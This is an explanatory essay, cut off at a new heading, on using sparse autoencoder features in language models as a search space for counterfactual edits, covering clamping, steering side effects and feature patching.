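# Sparse autoencoder features as a search space for counterfactual edits

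## What latent counterfactuals assume and what a sparse autoencoder provides

A counterfactual explanation of a model's output describes a small change that would have altered that output. For example, a language model (a neural network that predicts how a text continues) should continue "The key to the cabinets" with "is". A good explanation of what would make it write "are" instead is that the subject would have to be plural. This is a property of the sentence, and anyone can test the explanation by changing "key" to "keys" and running the model again.

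Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, proposed giving counterfactual explanations to people subject to automated decisions. In their example, a bank refuses a loan to someone who earns £30,000 but would have granted it if they earned £45,000. The applicant learns one fact the decision depended on, and the bank doesn't have to disclose how its model works.

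A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small network trained on the internal states of a larger one to break each state into a few components from a set of thousands or millions. If those components matched properties that a person can name, such as "plural subject", one could search for counterfactuals by changing the components directly.

### The nearest change and its trouble with images

Wachter and colleagues cast the search as an optimisation problem. Let x be the original input, f the model, y′ the output one would like to see, and d a measure of distance between inputs. The counterfactual x′ solves

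min over x′, max over λ:  λ · (f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′)

The squared term measures how far the model's output still is from y′, and d measures how far the input has moved. In practice, a solver finds the best x′ for a fixed weight λ, raises λ, and repeats until the output is close enough to y′. For classifiers, *FASTER-CE* (Sharma, Henderson and colleagues, 2022) states the problem as minimising the distance to the original under the constraint that the class changes. A flip is a change of decision caused by an edit.

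The counterfactual depends heavily on the distance function d. Wachter and colleagues trained a small network to predict law students' first-year grades from their race, earlier grades and entrance exam score, then searched for changes that would move a student's prediction to the average. With squared distance, the search returned values such as 0.3 and −0.4 for race, which the data record only as 0 or 1. It also tended to change earlier grades rather than exam scores, because grades run on a smaller scale. Forcing race to 0 or 1 removed the impossible values, and rescaling each variable by its spread corrected the bias toward changing grades. As a default, they suggest summing the absolute changes, each divided by the variable's typical deviation from its median, because minimizing this distance tends to change only a few variables.

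A person can spot a meaningless value among three variables, but an image has thousands of pixels. The smallest change to an image that flips a classifier is typically an adversarial perturbation, a faint pattern that people barely perceive. Wachter and colleagues call this "a counterfactual by a different name" because it meets the objective exactly. However, the altered image seems to lie slightly outside the space of real images. They conclude that a counterfactual must come from a possible world, and that this matters at least as much as its closeness to the original.

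### Searching a code instead of the pixels

A search for latent counterfactuals moves a point in a learned representation, and a decoder turns the moved point back into an input. The representation usually comes from an autoencoder, in which an encoder network E compresses the input into a short code and a decoder network D rebuilds the input from that code. Because D was trained only to produce outputs like its training data, a shifted code should still decode to something plausible.

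*Latent-CF* (Balasubramanian, Sharpe and colleagues, 2020) is a deliberately simple version. It encodes x as z = E(x), computes the classifier's output on the decoded image, f(D(z)), and adjusts z by gradient descent until that output reaches the target probability. The decoded image is the counterfactual. On handwritten fours and nines, gradient descent on raw pixels altered 96.9% of the pixels, the weighted distance of Wachter and colleagues reduced this to 46.5%, and Latent-CF altered 29.7%. Latent-CF's images also looked more typical of the target class, though the measure scores each pixel separately and could miss an implausible combination. A more elaborate pixel-space method altered only 15.5% of the pixels but took 7.3 seconds per image, compared with 1.4 for Latent-CF.

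The loan data show a weakness in Latent-CF that is not visible in the digit data. To bring one applicant's predicted default risk from 94.6% to below 50%, Latent-CF cut the loan from $22,000 to $12,600, raised the credit score from 589 to 656, lowered the debt-to-income ratio, slightly raised the income, and also raised the interest rate from 9.2% to 11.3%. A single path through the latent code changed every continuous variable at once, so the result doesn't show which changes mattered.

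Sharma and colleagues tried to prevent this by fitting a direction in the code to each input variable and making the directions orthogonal. A step along one direction could still change several variables after decoding, so they added a repair step that resets the other variables and checks whether the prediction still flips. Zhao, Broelemann and Kasneci (2023), in *Counterfactual Explanation for Regression via Disentanglement in Latent Space*, build the separation into training instead. They train a second network to predict the model's output from the code, and train the encoder to make that prediction fail. For a model that estimates how far a digit has been rotated, the code then keeps the handwriting style but loses the angle, which the decoder receives as a separate number. One can then rotate the digit by 45 degrees without changing its style. The method separates only the predicted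 quantity from everything else, and does so because the training objective includes a term for it.

StylEx, the best-known latent method for images, looks for many separate attributes. *Explaining in Style* (Lang et al., 2021) builds it on StyleGAN2, an image generator whose internal "style" coordinates often control one visible attribute each. It trains the generator together with an encoder and adds a penalty whenever the classifier under study gives different outputs for an image and its reconstruction. A search procedure then changes each style coordinate in both directions over a set of images, keeps the one with the largest average effect on the classifier, sets aside the images that coordinate is enough to explain, and repeats. For a classifier of cats and dogs, it found coordinates for eye shape, ear fold and mouth opening.

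Lang and colleagues tested whether people could recognise these attributes by showing them two animations of one attribute and asking which of two further animations showed the same one. For cats and dogs, participants were right 93% of the time, compared with 65% for coordinates that an earlier method had selected from a standard generator.

The penalty tied to the classifier mattered most when the details that decided the classification were small. On retinal photographs, changing at most ten coordinates flipped a disease classifier on every image when the generator had trained with the classifier, and on none when it had not. Without that training the generator drew only healthy retinas, so the latent code had no coordinate for the features the classifier relied on. For perceived age in faces, the two versions flipped almost the same share of images, 93.9% and 93.0%. A replication, *[Re]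 Explaining in Style*, had to write its own training procedure and code because the originals were missing, so outsiders could not simply rerun the set-up that produced the original figures.

### Five requirements on a code

These methods succeed or fail on different properties of the code they search. Five of them matter for any latent counterfactual:

1. Meaning: each coordinate corresponds to a concept, that is, a property a person can name, and to the same one on every input.
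2. Separability: changing one coordinate leaves the concepts carried by the others as they were. Coordinates with this property are disentangled.
3. Coverage: together the coordinates carry everything on which the model's output depends.
4. Realism: an edited point still resembles something that real inputs produce.
5. Display: one can show the edit to a person, as a picture, a sentence or at least a reliable description.

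Latent-CF does fairly well on realism and display, but its coordinates have no names. StylEx's coordinates are considerably more meaningful and separable, but the retina result shows that a search can fail completely when coverage is missing. A gap in coverage is also hard to notice from the explanations themselves, because a code that lacks a variable can only produce counterfactuals that leave that variable unchanged. Wachter and colleagues point out that such counterfactuals are not evidence that the variable was irrelevant.

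Both methods also search the latent code of a second network. A StylEx coordinate describes something in the picture that the classifier reacts to, but it need not match any quantity the classifier computes. In the sentence about the key, changing "key" to "keys" both makes the subject plural and puts a different word in the text, and a single flip cannot show which of these the model responded to. Editing the model's own representation of grammatical number might show this.

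### Superposition and the sparse autoencoder

Each layer of a network computes an activation for each token (a word or piece of a word) or image patch. The activation is a vector h of perhaps several thousand numbers, called neurons. Many neurons respond to several unrelated things, so the obvious edit, changing a single neuron, often disturbs several concepts.

Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) offered an explanation in *Toy Models of Superposition*. A layer can represent a property of the input as a direction in the space of activations, and it can represent more properties than it has dimensions if the directions overlap slightly. They call this superposition. A space of n dimensions has only n directions at right angles to each other, but the number of directions at nearly right angles grows exponentially with n. In one experiment, they trained a tiny network to store five properties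 in two dimensions. When the properties were always present, the network kept the two most important and dropped the rest. When each was absent 90% of the time, the network kept all five and arranged their directions as a pentagon.

The drawback is interference, which makes the presence of one property look like a faint presence of its neighbours. The network can tolerate this as long as few properties are present together, and a nonlinear step can filter out much of the noise. How well an outsider can read the properties back depends on the method. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) shows this with two properties stored in a single dimension. Any linear readout leaves at least half of the variation in each property unexplained, while a readout that also sets negative values to zero (ReLU) recovers both almost perfectly as they become rarer.

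An SAE is an attempt to undo superposition in a trained network whose properties nobody has listed in advance. It has one nonlinear encoding step and one linear decoding step:

z = σ(W_enc h + b_enc)

ĥ = D z + b_dec

The vector z has many more entries than h, and σ sets most of them to zero. Each entry stands for one feature, the SAE's learned unit, and the number in it is the feature value on that input. Each column of D is the decoder direction of one feature, and the columns together form the dictionary. The output ĥ is a constant plus a sum of a few dictionary directions, each multiplied by its feature value. Editing a feature value therefore moves the activation along that feature's decoder direction. *Steering LLMs?* (Jørgensen and Hansen, 2026) describes the encoder as a detector and the decoder as a generator. It takes the decoder directions as the learned representations, since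 the weights that best detect a signal need not point along it.

Training adjusts all the weights to minimise

L = ‖h − ĥ‖² + λ S(z)

over a large collection of activations. The first term is the squared difference between the activation and its reconstruction. The second grows with the number or size of the nonzero feature values, and λ sets how much it counts. Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023), in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, used ReLU for σ and the sum of the feature values for S, a penalty that also shrinks values which ought to be large. Two later designs avoid the shrinkage. In a TopK SAE, which Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, scaled up to 16 million features on GPT-4, σ keeps the k largest values and zeroes the rest, so the loss needs no sparsity term. In the JumpReLU SAE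 of Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *Jumping Ahead*, σ zeroes every value below a threshold learned for that feature and leaves larger values unchanged, while S counts the active features. Whatever the design, the two aims conflict. For a given training method and dictionary size, fewer active features usually mean a worse reconstruction, and some part of h, the reconstruction error, always stays outside the sum.

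### What the loss does not ask for

This loss includes none of the five requirements. The argument for SAEs is that sparsity will satisfy some of them indirectly. If activations are sums of a few directions from a large set, then a network that has to rebuild them from a few directions should learn those same directions. Cunningham and colleagues cite both theory and experiments in which a sparsity penalty recovers the directions that generated the data.

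However, how well an SAE recovers the true directions is sensitive to its settings. Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP*, a survey of 138 studies, treat recovering a given structure as a separate goal from achieving a low loss. They report an experiment on artificial data with 128 known directions, in which a TopK SAE recovered 98.4% of them with k set to 20 and 23.4% with k set to 50. Nobody can check k this way for a real language model, because nobody knows its true directions or how many are active at once.

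The requirement that features be meaningful has the most evidence in its favour, but that evidence is uneven. Cunningham and colleagues had GPT-4 describe each feature from sample texts, then scored the description by how well it predicted the feature's values on other texts. On average, their features scored higher than neurons or the other sets of directions they tried, although the advantage shrank to almost nothing in the last layer. The first five features of one dictionary scored between −0.11 and 0.57, where 1 would be a perfect correlation. The best of them responded to the number 5, and more weakly to personal names and some nouns. Gao and colleagues point out that a dictionary can have ideal loss even if its features have no structure. An infinitely large dictionary with a single active feature per input could reconstruct every activation perfectly by having an entry for each. Shi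 and colleagues found that SAEs whose directions barely moved from their random starting points scored close to fully trained ones on several common evaluations.

The loss does not ensure separability either, because it contains no term for independence between features. If two concepts nearly always occur together, one feature that covers both has a lower sparsity penalty than two separate features, since it adds one active entry instead of two. An edit to that feature will change both concepts. There are also general proofs that unsupervised training cannot guarantee disentangled coordinates without further assumptions.

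An SAE's features may not cover everything that affects the model's output, a problem StylEx also faced with retinal images. The reconstruction term penalizes a missing piece of the activation by its length, whatever its effect on the output, so leaving out a short component that decides between "is" and "are" adds little to the loss. Lang and colleagues addressed this by including the classifier in the training loss. The standard SAE loss involves only the activation and its reconstruction, and Jørgensen and Hansen note that nothing guarantees an exhaustive list of features.

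An SAE doesn't ensure that edited activations are realistic, because it is trained only on activations from real inputs and no term in the loss evaluates an edited one. Lamsiyah and colleagues caution that even a carefully controlled edit may leave the range of activations that natural inputs produce. An SAE also doesn't provide a way to display the edit, since its decoder returns another vector of several thousand numbers, whereas the decoder in StylEx returns a picture.

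### Three things that "counterfactual" can mean

Because of this difference between the decoders, "counterfactual" can mean three things. We can write the model's output on x as g(φ(x)), where φ is the layers up to the one that the SAE reads and g is the layers after it. For Wachter and colleagues, the counterfactual is an edited input x′. Work on SAEs often uses the word for an edited activation h′, made by changing feature values and then passed to g. People also use it for the changed output, such as the word "are", a new class label, or a whole new paragraph.

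In Latent-CF and StylEx, the edited code decodes to an edited image, and the classifier processes that image from its first layer to its last. The changed output is therefore the classifier's output for an image that anyone can inspect. An SAE edit is made partway through the model. It produces h′ and the output g(h′) but no edited input, and there may be no sentence x′ for which φ(x′) equals h′. Conversely, a small edit to the sentence, such as replacing "key" with "keys", can change many feature values at the changed word and at every later one.

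The three objects therefore support different claims. If raising one feature's value makes the model write "are", the model's output depends on that feature's direction in that layer, at least for an edit of that size. But the input is still "The key to the cabinets". To claim that a plural subject would have had the same effect, we need reason to think that the feature represents grammatical number and that a real plural subject would change the activation in a similar way.

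## Clamping a feature: the edit, its size and its effects

Clamping means setting a feature's value to a chosen number while the network runs, for example raising a "plural subject" feature on "The key to the cabinets". There are two formulas for the altered activation, and they give different results. The outcome can also depend heavily on the number chosen. A feature's label is an unreliable guide to what the edit will do.

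### Two formulas for the edit

Suppose we want the feature values z′ instead of z. One option is to decode the new values and use the result in place of the activation:

h′ = D z′ + b_dec

The other is to keep the original activation and add only the difference:

h′ = h + D(z′ − z)

If only feature k changes, this simplifies to

h′ = h + (z′_k − z_k) d_k

where d_k is the decoder direction of feature k. To compare the two formulas, write the activation as its reconstruction plus the reconstruction error e, so that h = Dz + b_dec + e. Adding the difference then gives Dz′ + b_dec + e, which is the decoded result plus e. This is why adding the difference is called an error-preserving edit. Decoding discards e, which may be enough to change a close decision by itself.

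If no feature value changes, the error-preserving edit returns h and the model behaves normally. Decoding returns ĥ, which may change the output even with no feature edited. An experiment that decodes should therefore compare the edited run with a run on ĥ. *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions* (Hoang, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2026) makes this comparison when measuring the effect of removing a feature. The error-preserving edit is usually the better choice for a counterfactual explanation, because the explanation is about the decision the model made from h.

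A small example shows what the edit does. Let the dictionary have two directions, d1 = (1, 0, 0) and d2 = (0.6, 0.8, 0), and no constant term. On some input the feature values are 2 and 1, and the reconstruction error is (0, 0, 0.5). The activation is then

h = 2·(1, 0, 0) + 1·(0.6, 0.8, 0) + (0, 0, 0.5) = (2.6, 0.8, 0.5)

Suppose the rest of the model computes a score as a weighted sum, with weights w = (1, −1, 1) called the readout, and outputs "yes" if the score is above zero. The score is 2.6 − 0.8 + 0.5 = 2.3, so the output is "yes".

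Setting z1 to 0 while keeping the error changes the activation to (0.6, 0.8, 0.5) and lowers the score to 0.3. Feature 1 supplied 2.0 of the original 2.3, but the answer is still yes without it. It would therefore be wrong to explain the decision by claiming that the answer would have been no without feature 1.

The edit also reduced the activation's projection on d2, from 2.6 × 0.6 + 0.8 × 0.8 = 2.2 to 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.8 × 0.8 = 1.0, although z2 is still 1. A later part of the network that read along d2 would receive this projection as its signal. The two directions overlap (d1 · d2 = 0.6), so removing two units of d1 lowers the projection on d2 by 1.2. Superposition makes such overlaps unavoidable. In general, changing feature k by δ changes the projection on d_j by δ(d_k · d_j).

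Whether the overlap does harm depends on how later layers use the activation. The weights (0, 1.25, 0) give exactly 1 before and after the edit, because they ignore the first dimension. An SAE encoder could use these weights for feature 2, in which case re-encoding the edited activation would show no change in feature 2, even though a layer that projects the activation onto d2 would receive less than half its earlier signal. Checking an edit with the SAE's own encoder can therefore miss side effects.

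### Choosing the number

Setting a feature's value to zero is called ablation. Most features are zero on most inputs, so zero is an ordinary value, but ablation changes nothing where the feature is already zero. Scaling, which multiplies the current value by a factor, also changes nothing there. One can also set the value to its mean over a data set, which is close to zero for a rarely active feature unless one averages only over the inputs on which it is active. Another option is the largest value seen in a data set, and some experiments use multiples of it.

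Suppose that feature 1 in the example has a mean of 0.1 over a large data set and an observed maximum of 4. With the error kept, the options give these scores:

| Choice | New z1 | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Ablation | 0 | 0.3 |
| Mean over the data set | 0.1 | 0.4 |
| Scaling by one half | 1 | 1.3 |
| Observed maximum | 4 | 4.3 |
| Ten times the maximum | 40 | 40.3 |
| Minus five times the maximum | −20 | −19.7 |

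Only the last choice flips the decision. Any value below −0.3 would do so, but an encoder that ends in ReLU never produces a negative value, so the edited activation probably corresponds to no input.

Very large positive values also cause a problem, because they nearly erase everything except the clamped feature. At ten times the maximum, the activation is (40.6, 0.8, 0.5), about fifteen times as long as the original and almost parallel to d1. In most language models, each layer rescales the activation to a standard length before using it. This would shrink the other two numbers to about a fifteenth of their former size.

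Many experiments add a constant instead of clamping, so that h′ = h + α d_k on every input. For a single token the two are interchangeable, since any clamp amounts to adding some constant. Over many tokens they differ, because the same clamp can suppress the feature on one token and amplify it on another. Clamping z1 to 1, for example, lowers it where it was 2 and raises it where it was 0. *Pre-Intervention Prediction of Sparse Autoencoder Steering Side Effects* (Duan, 2026) adds a constant to avoid this reversal, but the feature's final value then varies from token to token and can exceed the observed maximum where the feature was already strong.

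The size of a constant should also be judged relative to the typical length of the activation. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen (2026) measured average lengths of about 1,577 in Qwen3-1.7B, 772 in Gemma-2-2B and 35 in Llama-3.1-8B at the layers they edited in *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features*. Adding 10 units along a feature's direction is therefore a substantial edit in the Llama model but a negligible one in the Qwen model.

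### The Golden Gate Bridge feature

The best-known clamping experiments used Claude 3 Sonnet, a language model that Anthropic released in March 2024. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) trained three SAEs, with about 1, 4 and 34 million features, on activations from the residual stream halfway through the model. The residual stream is the running total to which each layer adds its output. On average, fewer than 300 features were active on a token, and the reconstructions explained at least 65% of the variance in the activations.

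One feature in the largest dictionary activated most strongly on references to the Golden Gate Bridge. It responded to the bridge in several languages and in images, although the SAE was trained only on text. When Templeton and colleagues clamped this feature to ten times its maximum, the model described itself as the Golden Gate Bridge. Anthropic then briefly offered the public a version of Claude with the feature turned up. In *Golden Gate Claude*, Willison reports that its first suggestion was "Golden Gate" when he asked it for names for a pet pelican.

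Templeton and colleagues chose the label by looking at inputs on which the feature was active, then clamped the feature on prompts where it was inactive, so the steered answers were new evidence for the label. It is less clear how much of the feature's activity the label describes. Nearly all of the feature's highest values occur on references to the bridge, but lower values also occur on other San Francisco landmarks, similar bridges and other monuments. *Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity* objects that the feature is irrelevant to the bridge most of the time it is active, so naming it after its strongest examples gives a false sense of security. Templeton and colleagues had already argued that the largest values have the most influence on the model's behaviour. That is a fair defence of the clamping experiment, which used an enormous value. It is a weaker defence of using the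 label to explain an ordinary decision, where the feature may have a low value and setting it to zero may remove something other than the bridge.

The overlap problem from the small example applies here too. Templeton and colleagues at Anthropic found features for Alcatraz Island and Ghirardelli Square, both in San Francisco, near the bridge feature. They measured nearness by the angle between decoder directions, so a large push along the bridge feature's direction also raises the projection on its neighbours.

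Templeton and colleagues' experiments on computer code come closer to counterfactual explanations. One feature was active on many kinds of programming error. Clamping it to three times its maximum made the model predict an error message for a correct program. Clamping it to minus five times its maximum on a program with a misspelled variable made the model predict the output the program would have given without the mistake. Another feature was active on functions that add numbers. The model normally gave 2 as the output of a function that multiplies 1 by 2. With the addition feature clamped to five times its maximum, it gave 3, with the explanation that the function returns the sum of its inputs.

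The addition result is easy to check by editing the input instead. If the multiplication sign in the program is replaced with a plus sign, the correct answer is also 3. Editing the activation and editing the program lead to the same output, which is good evidence that the feature represents the concept in its label. The bridge result has no obvious equivalent check. A prompt about the Golden Gate Bridge would presumably not make Claude claim to be the bridge, so this behaviour is better evidence of the effect of tenfold clamping than of the feature's normal role.

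### When the label and the effect come apart

These were single prompts, chosen because the results were striking. Anthropic's *Evaluating feature steering* (2024) reports a more systematic test on the same model, covering 29 features related to social bias and political views. The researchers added a constant along each feature's direction, using nine steering factors between −20 and 20. They tested the steered model on general knowledge and medical questions, a benchmark of nine kinds of social bias, and opinion questions about abortion and immigration.

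For all 29 features, factors between −5 and 5 did little damage to general knowledge, but accuracy fell sharply outside that range. Anthropic suggests that adding a constant may produce internal states that are "ungrammatical" for the model, and lists scaling already active features as one alternative to try. The safe range doesn't seem to be universal, since Sprejer, Stanchi and colleagues (2026) found that feature steering substantially worsened performance even when it controlled the targeted behaviour.

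Within the safe range, many features had the effects their labels suggest. Moving the factor for a "pro-life and anti-abortion stance" feature from −5 to 5 raised the share of anti-abortion answers by 50%, and a "left-wing political ideologies" feature lowered it by 47%. But the pro-life feature also raised the share of anti-immigration answers by 21.6%, compared with 3.9% for a feature specifically about immigration. A "gender bias awareness" feature raised the gender bias score by 10% and the age bias score by 13%, although it isn't necessarily active in text about age.

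This experiment shows that clamping the pro-life feature can change the model's answers on immigration, but it does not establish that the concept of abortion influenced the unedited answers. The feature may have been inactive on those questions, and its direction may overlap with something else that later layers use. Anthropic also notes that a feature's label doesn't indicate the direction of its effect. Turning up a feature that is active in discussions of gender bias could make answers more or less biased, and in this case the measured bias increased.

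The exact figures are uncertain because the researchers estimated each answer's probability from only ten samples. They also steered the model while it processed the question as well as while it answered, so some of the change may come from a distorted interpretation of the question. In a small comparison, rewording the prompt had similar side effects, so some of the links between topics may lie in the model rather than in the SAE. Anthropic's main explanation doesn't depend on these details. Researchers choose a feature's label from the texts on which it is active, without checking how the feature affects the output.

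### The same edit in different contexts

A further difficulty is that one edit can have different effects on different inputs. In the small example, lowering z1 by 2 always lowers the score by 2, because the readout is a fixed weighted sum. In a real model, the layers after the edit are nonlinear. For a small step α, the change in the output is approximately

g(h + α d_k) − g(h) ≈ α J(h) d_k

where J(h) is the table of sensitivities of each output to each number in the activation. The direction d_k is the same on every input, but J(h) depends on the rest of the activation, so the effect does too.

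Duan measured how much a feature's effect varies between passages, for 300 features in each of four models. Duan added one unit of a feature's decoder direction at the last token of short Wikipedia passages and recorded the change in the logits, the model's scores for every possible next token. A feature's stability is the average similarity between its effect in one passage and its mean effect over all passages, ignoring the sign. It is 1 if the effects always lie along one line and close to 0 if they are unrelated. Duan also counted how many features of a second SAE, a few layers later, changed noticeably, and divided this number by the size of the effect on the logits.

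Duan then tried to predict these side effects from statistics that require no steering, such as how often a feature is active and how close its decoder direction is to others. Predictions of how many later features moved were moderately good, with a rank correlation with the measured values of 0.38 to 0.63 on held-out features, depending on the model. In GPT-2 small, the best single predictor was how crowded the dictionary is around the feature's direction, with a correlation of 0.47, as one would expect if overlap between directions causes side effects. In Llama-3.1-8B, the best predictor was instead how strongly the direction affects the logits when applied to them directly, so crowding isn't a general explanation.

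Choosing features by their predicted cleanliness helped somewhat. In Llama-3.1-8B, the features predicted to be clean moved 0.21 later features per unit of effect, compared with 0.28 for those predicted to be messy. Their stability was hardly better, at 0.220 compared with 0.212. The features predicted to be clean had a stability of 0.61 in GPT-2 small and 0.88 in the tiny Pythia-70M, but only 0.17 in Gemma-2-2B. In Llama and Gemma, then, even the features selected as clean had effects that varied greatly from passage to passage. These figures don't establish that steering gets less stable as models grow, because the models also differ in their SAEs, and one unit is a much larger step in some than in others.

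Hoang and colleagues studied the shape of this variation in Gemma-2-2B, using three SAEs with about 65,000 features each. They removed a feature in every context where it was active, one context at a time, and compared the resulting changes in the logits. They distinguished value-like features, which carry a fixed piece of information, such as which country a city is in, from pointer-like features, which support an operation on whatever the prompt contains, such as copying a word from earlier in the text. They found the value-like features by looking for ones that could switch the model's answer from one country to another.

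Very few value-like or pointer-like features had one consistent effect. Among value-like features with enough data to analyse, the effects pointed in a single direction for 5 of 7,715, 14 of 1,167 and 6 of 1,750 in the three SAEs, and were confined to a few directions for between 14% and 36%. Of 239 pointer-like features, three had effects in a single direction. This makes sense for copying, because a feature that helps copy "apple" in one prompt and "car" in another has to raise different logits each time.

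A feature can be important to a task even when its effect on the output is too inconsistent for a fixed list of words to describe. Hoang and colleagues tested a model on a task that required it to look up labels in the prompt. Removing nine of the pointer-like features together, while keeping the reconstruction error, reduced accuracy from 100% to 18.4%. Removing nine other features with similar activity left accuracy at 93.6% on average.

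These results are less damaging to counterfactual explanations than they may seem. Hoang and colleagues compared changes across the whole vocabulary and used strict thresholds for what counts as a single direction. A counterfactual usually concerns only two outputs, such as "is" and "are". A feature could shift that contrast reliably even if its effects on thousands of other words varied. Researchers need to test each contrast on many sentences, because a flip in one sentence is weak evidence that the same edit will cause a flip in another.

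### Is there a dose along one axis?

So far we have treated a feature's value as an amount, so a higher value for "plural subject" should mean more evidence that the subject is plural. If this is right, clamping the feature to higher values should strengthen the same effect until the output breaks down.

Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen found features that don't produce more of the labeled behavior when pushed up. In Qwen3-1.7B, they studied a feature whose strongest examples were disclaimers such as "I don't have personal thoughts". They asked the model about its identity, added different multiples of the feature's direction, and counted the answers that contained a disclaimer. The unedited model included a disclaimer in 87.5% of its answers. Pushing the feature down by 1,000 units reduced this to 3.1%, as expected from the label. However, pushing it up by 500 units also reduced it, to 34.4%,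 and pushing it up by 1,000 reduced it to zero. At 500 units up, the model began to answer as a philosopher contemplating the nature of thought.

Part of this effect came from the text breaking down. Only 12 of the 96 answers at 500 units avoided repeating phrases and kept a varied vocabulary, compared with 89 of 96 without the edit. The usual automatic checks for garbled text, which look for very short answers and repeated words, flagged none of the edited answers. In Gemma-2-2B, pushing a similar feature down by 200 units cut disclaimers from 97.2% to 61.1% of answers and raised the share written in a collective "we" voice from 5.6% to 100%. These answers were as varied as normal text. The label "AI self-disclaimer" describes what this direction does near its usual values but doesn't predict the "we" voice at a moderate distance from them.

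*Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Hewitt, 2026) gives an extreme case, in which the size of an edit determines which task the model performs. The linear representation hypothesis holds that high-level concepts correspond to directions in activation space. In one common version, the length of a vector along such a direction gives the intensity of the concept. Hewitt used gradient descent to learn one vector v and four multipliers, α1 to α4. Adding α1v to the activation steers the model toward one task, such as responding in a negative tone, and adding α2v, α3v or α4v steers it toward three other tasks. Each multiplier produces only its own task, although all four edits lie on the same line.

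On Hewitt's line, a shorter move can be a different kind of change. This undermines the usual idea of a small edit in counterfactual explanations, because methods that search for the nearest flip assume that a shorter move along a direction is a smaller change of the same kind. If clamping a feature to 8 produces a flip, we can't infer that clamping it to 4 would produce a weaker version of the same effect, or that the flip at 8 has anything to do with the label.

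Hewitt's vector is arguably artificial, because gradient descent built it to have four effects, whereas an SAE learns its directions from activations on real text. Hewitt sees no reason to regard SAE directions as more natural, and asks anyone who disagrees to define naturalness in a way that avoids the counterexamples. This reply seems too quick for SAEs in particular, since one such vector doesn't tell us how often SAE features behave like it. Hewitt also accepts that some directions may be linear. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen screened the 50 top-ranked features in their Qwen model and found no further clean switch of this kind, but mostly because the text had already degenerated at the strengths where a switch might have appeared. We therefore still don't know how common such features are.

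A practical response is to try a range of values and report the output at each, not only at the value that produced a flip. If the probability of "are" rises steadily with the value of a "plural subject" feature, and the rest of the sentence stays normal, it is reasonable to treat that feature's value as a dose over the range tested. Values that the feature reaches on real inputs are safer than multiples of its maximum, because the evidence for its label comes from those values.

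Combining edits can also produce effects that none of them has alone. Hewitt also learned two vectors that each steer toward a task of their own, but whose sum steers toward an unrelated third task. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen found a similar problem with three SAE features that have nearly perpendicular directions, labelled "philosophy of mind", "AI self-disclaimer" and "wonder/cosmos". Pushing any one of them down by 500 units left recipes and car repair instructions intact, but pushing all three down by 500 units produced text that kept the layout of a recipe and had placeholders such as "Vc. 100+" in place of much of the content.

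The combined edit moved the activation further than any single edit did, so the controls were random edits that changed the activation's length and angle by the same amount. The placeholder pattern appeared in 7 of 72 answers after the combined edit and in 6 of 2,400 after random edits. Five other sets of three features, matched for size, damaged the text in other ways but never produced the pattern. These three features seem able to substitute for one another. If so, ablating one feature and seeing no change is weak evidence that it played no part in the decision.

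### Choosing features by what they do

*SAEs Are Good for Steering – If You Select the Right Features* (Arad, Mueller and Belinkov, 2025) addresses the mismatch between features' labels and their effects. According to Hoang and colleagues' summary, the paper distinguishes input features, which mainly capture patterns in the text the model reads, from output features, which affect the text it writes in ways people can understand. On this view, many disappointing results come from steering with input features, which researchers select because the examples that activate them most strongly look right. Selecting features by their effect on the output fixes much of the problem.

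This answer is convincing for anyone who wants to control a model, since getting Claude to talk about bridges doesn't require knowing when the feature is normally active. It also fits Anthropic's diagnosis that labels come from the wrong kind of evidence. But a feature with a clear average effect can still behave differently on a particular input.

Controlling the output with a feature is not enough for a counterfactual explanation. If we choose a feature because raising it makes the model write "are", it is almost circular to say that the model would have written "are" if the feature had been higher. An explanation in terms of plural subjects also requires the feature to be active when real subjects are plural. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen report that Arad and colleagues rarely found high input and output scores in the same feature. Selecting features by their effect on the output gives better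 edits, but it may therefore leave few features whose edits can be described in terms of the input.

Shukla's *Behavior Is Not Representation* provides similar evidence by working in the opposite direction, from steering vectors to features. Shukla took vectors that other methods had produced to steer Gemma-2-2B toward 950 concepts and broke them down into SAE features. If the model represents a concept by the feature with the matching label, that feature should be prominent in a vector that steers toward the concept, but it was among the top 20 in at most 0.4% of cases. The label may be on the wrong feature, or the vectors may change behaviour by a route that the model doesn't normally use. In either case, an edit can produce the right output without showing which concept the model originally relied on.

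## Copying feature values from a contrasting input

Feature-level patching copies feature values from a second input, the donor, whereas clamping requires the experimenter to choose them. To explain why a model continues "The boy near the teacher" with "has", we can set some of its features to the values they take on "The boys near the teacher", where the correct verb is "have". Each copied value is one that the feature actually reaches on a sentence anyone can read.

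### Patching step by step

Marks, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, used pairs like this one to study how models choose verb forms. With an SAE at a single layer, the procedure has four steps:

1. Run the model on both sentences and encode the activation at each token. The sentences need the same number of tokens, so that positions in one correspond to positions in the other.
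2. Choose a set F of features to patch.
3. Run the model on the original sentence again, and at each position replace the activation h with the h′ defined below.
4. Let the later layers run on h′ and measure the change in m = log P("have") − log P("has"), the model's preference between the two verbs.

The replacement is

h′ = h + λ Σ_{j in F} [z_j(donor) − z_j(original)] d_j

The formula is the error-preserving edit from the previous section, with new values taken from the donor. With λ = 1, the edit moves the selected features to the donor's values. A smaller λ moves them part of the way, and a larger one overshoots. If m goes from negative to positive, the edit has flipped the model's choice between "has" and "have".

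If F contains every feature in the dictionary and λ is 1, the formula gives the donor's reconstruction plus the original's reconstruction error. So even patching every feature doesn't reproduce the donor's activation, and it may fail to flip the verb if the error contains some of the information about grammatical number. A sensible first check is to copy the donor's whole activation at the same layer and positions. If that doesn't change the verb, failing to change it by copying selected features provides little evidence about those features.

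Copying real values also doesn't guarantee a realistic combination. If F contains a "plural subject" feature but not the matching "singular subject" feature, both will be active after the patch, which may never happen on a real sentence.

### The donor determines the question

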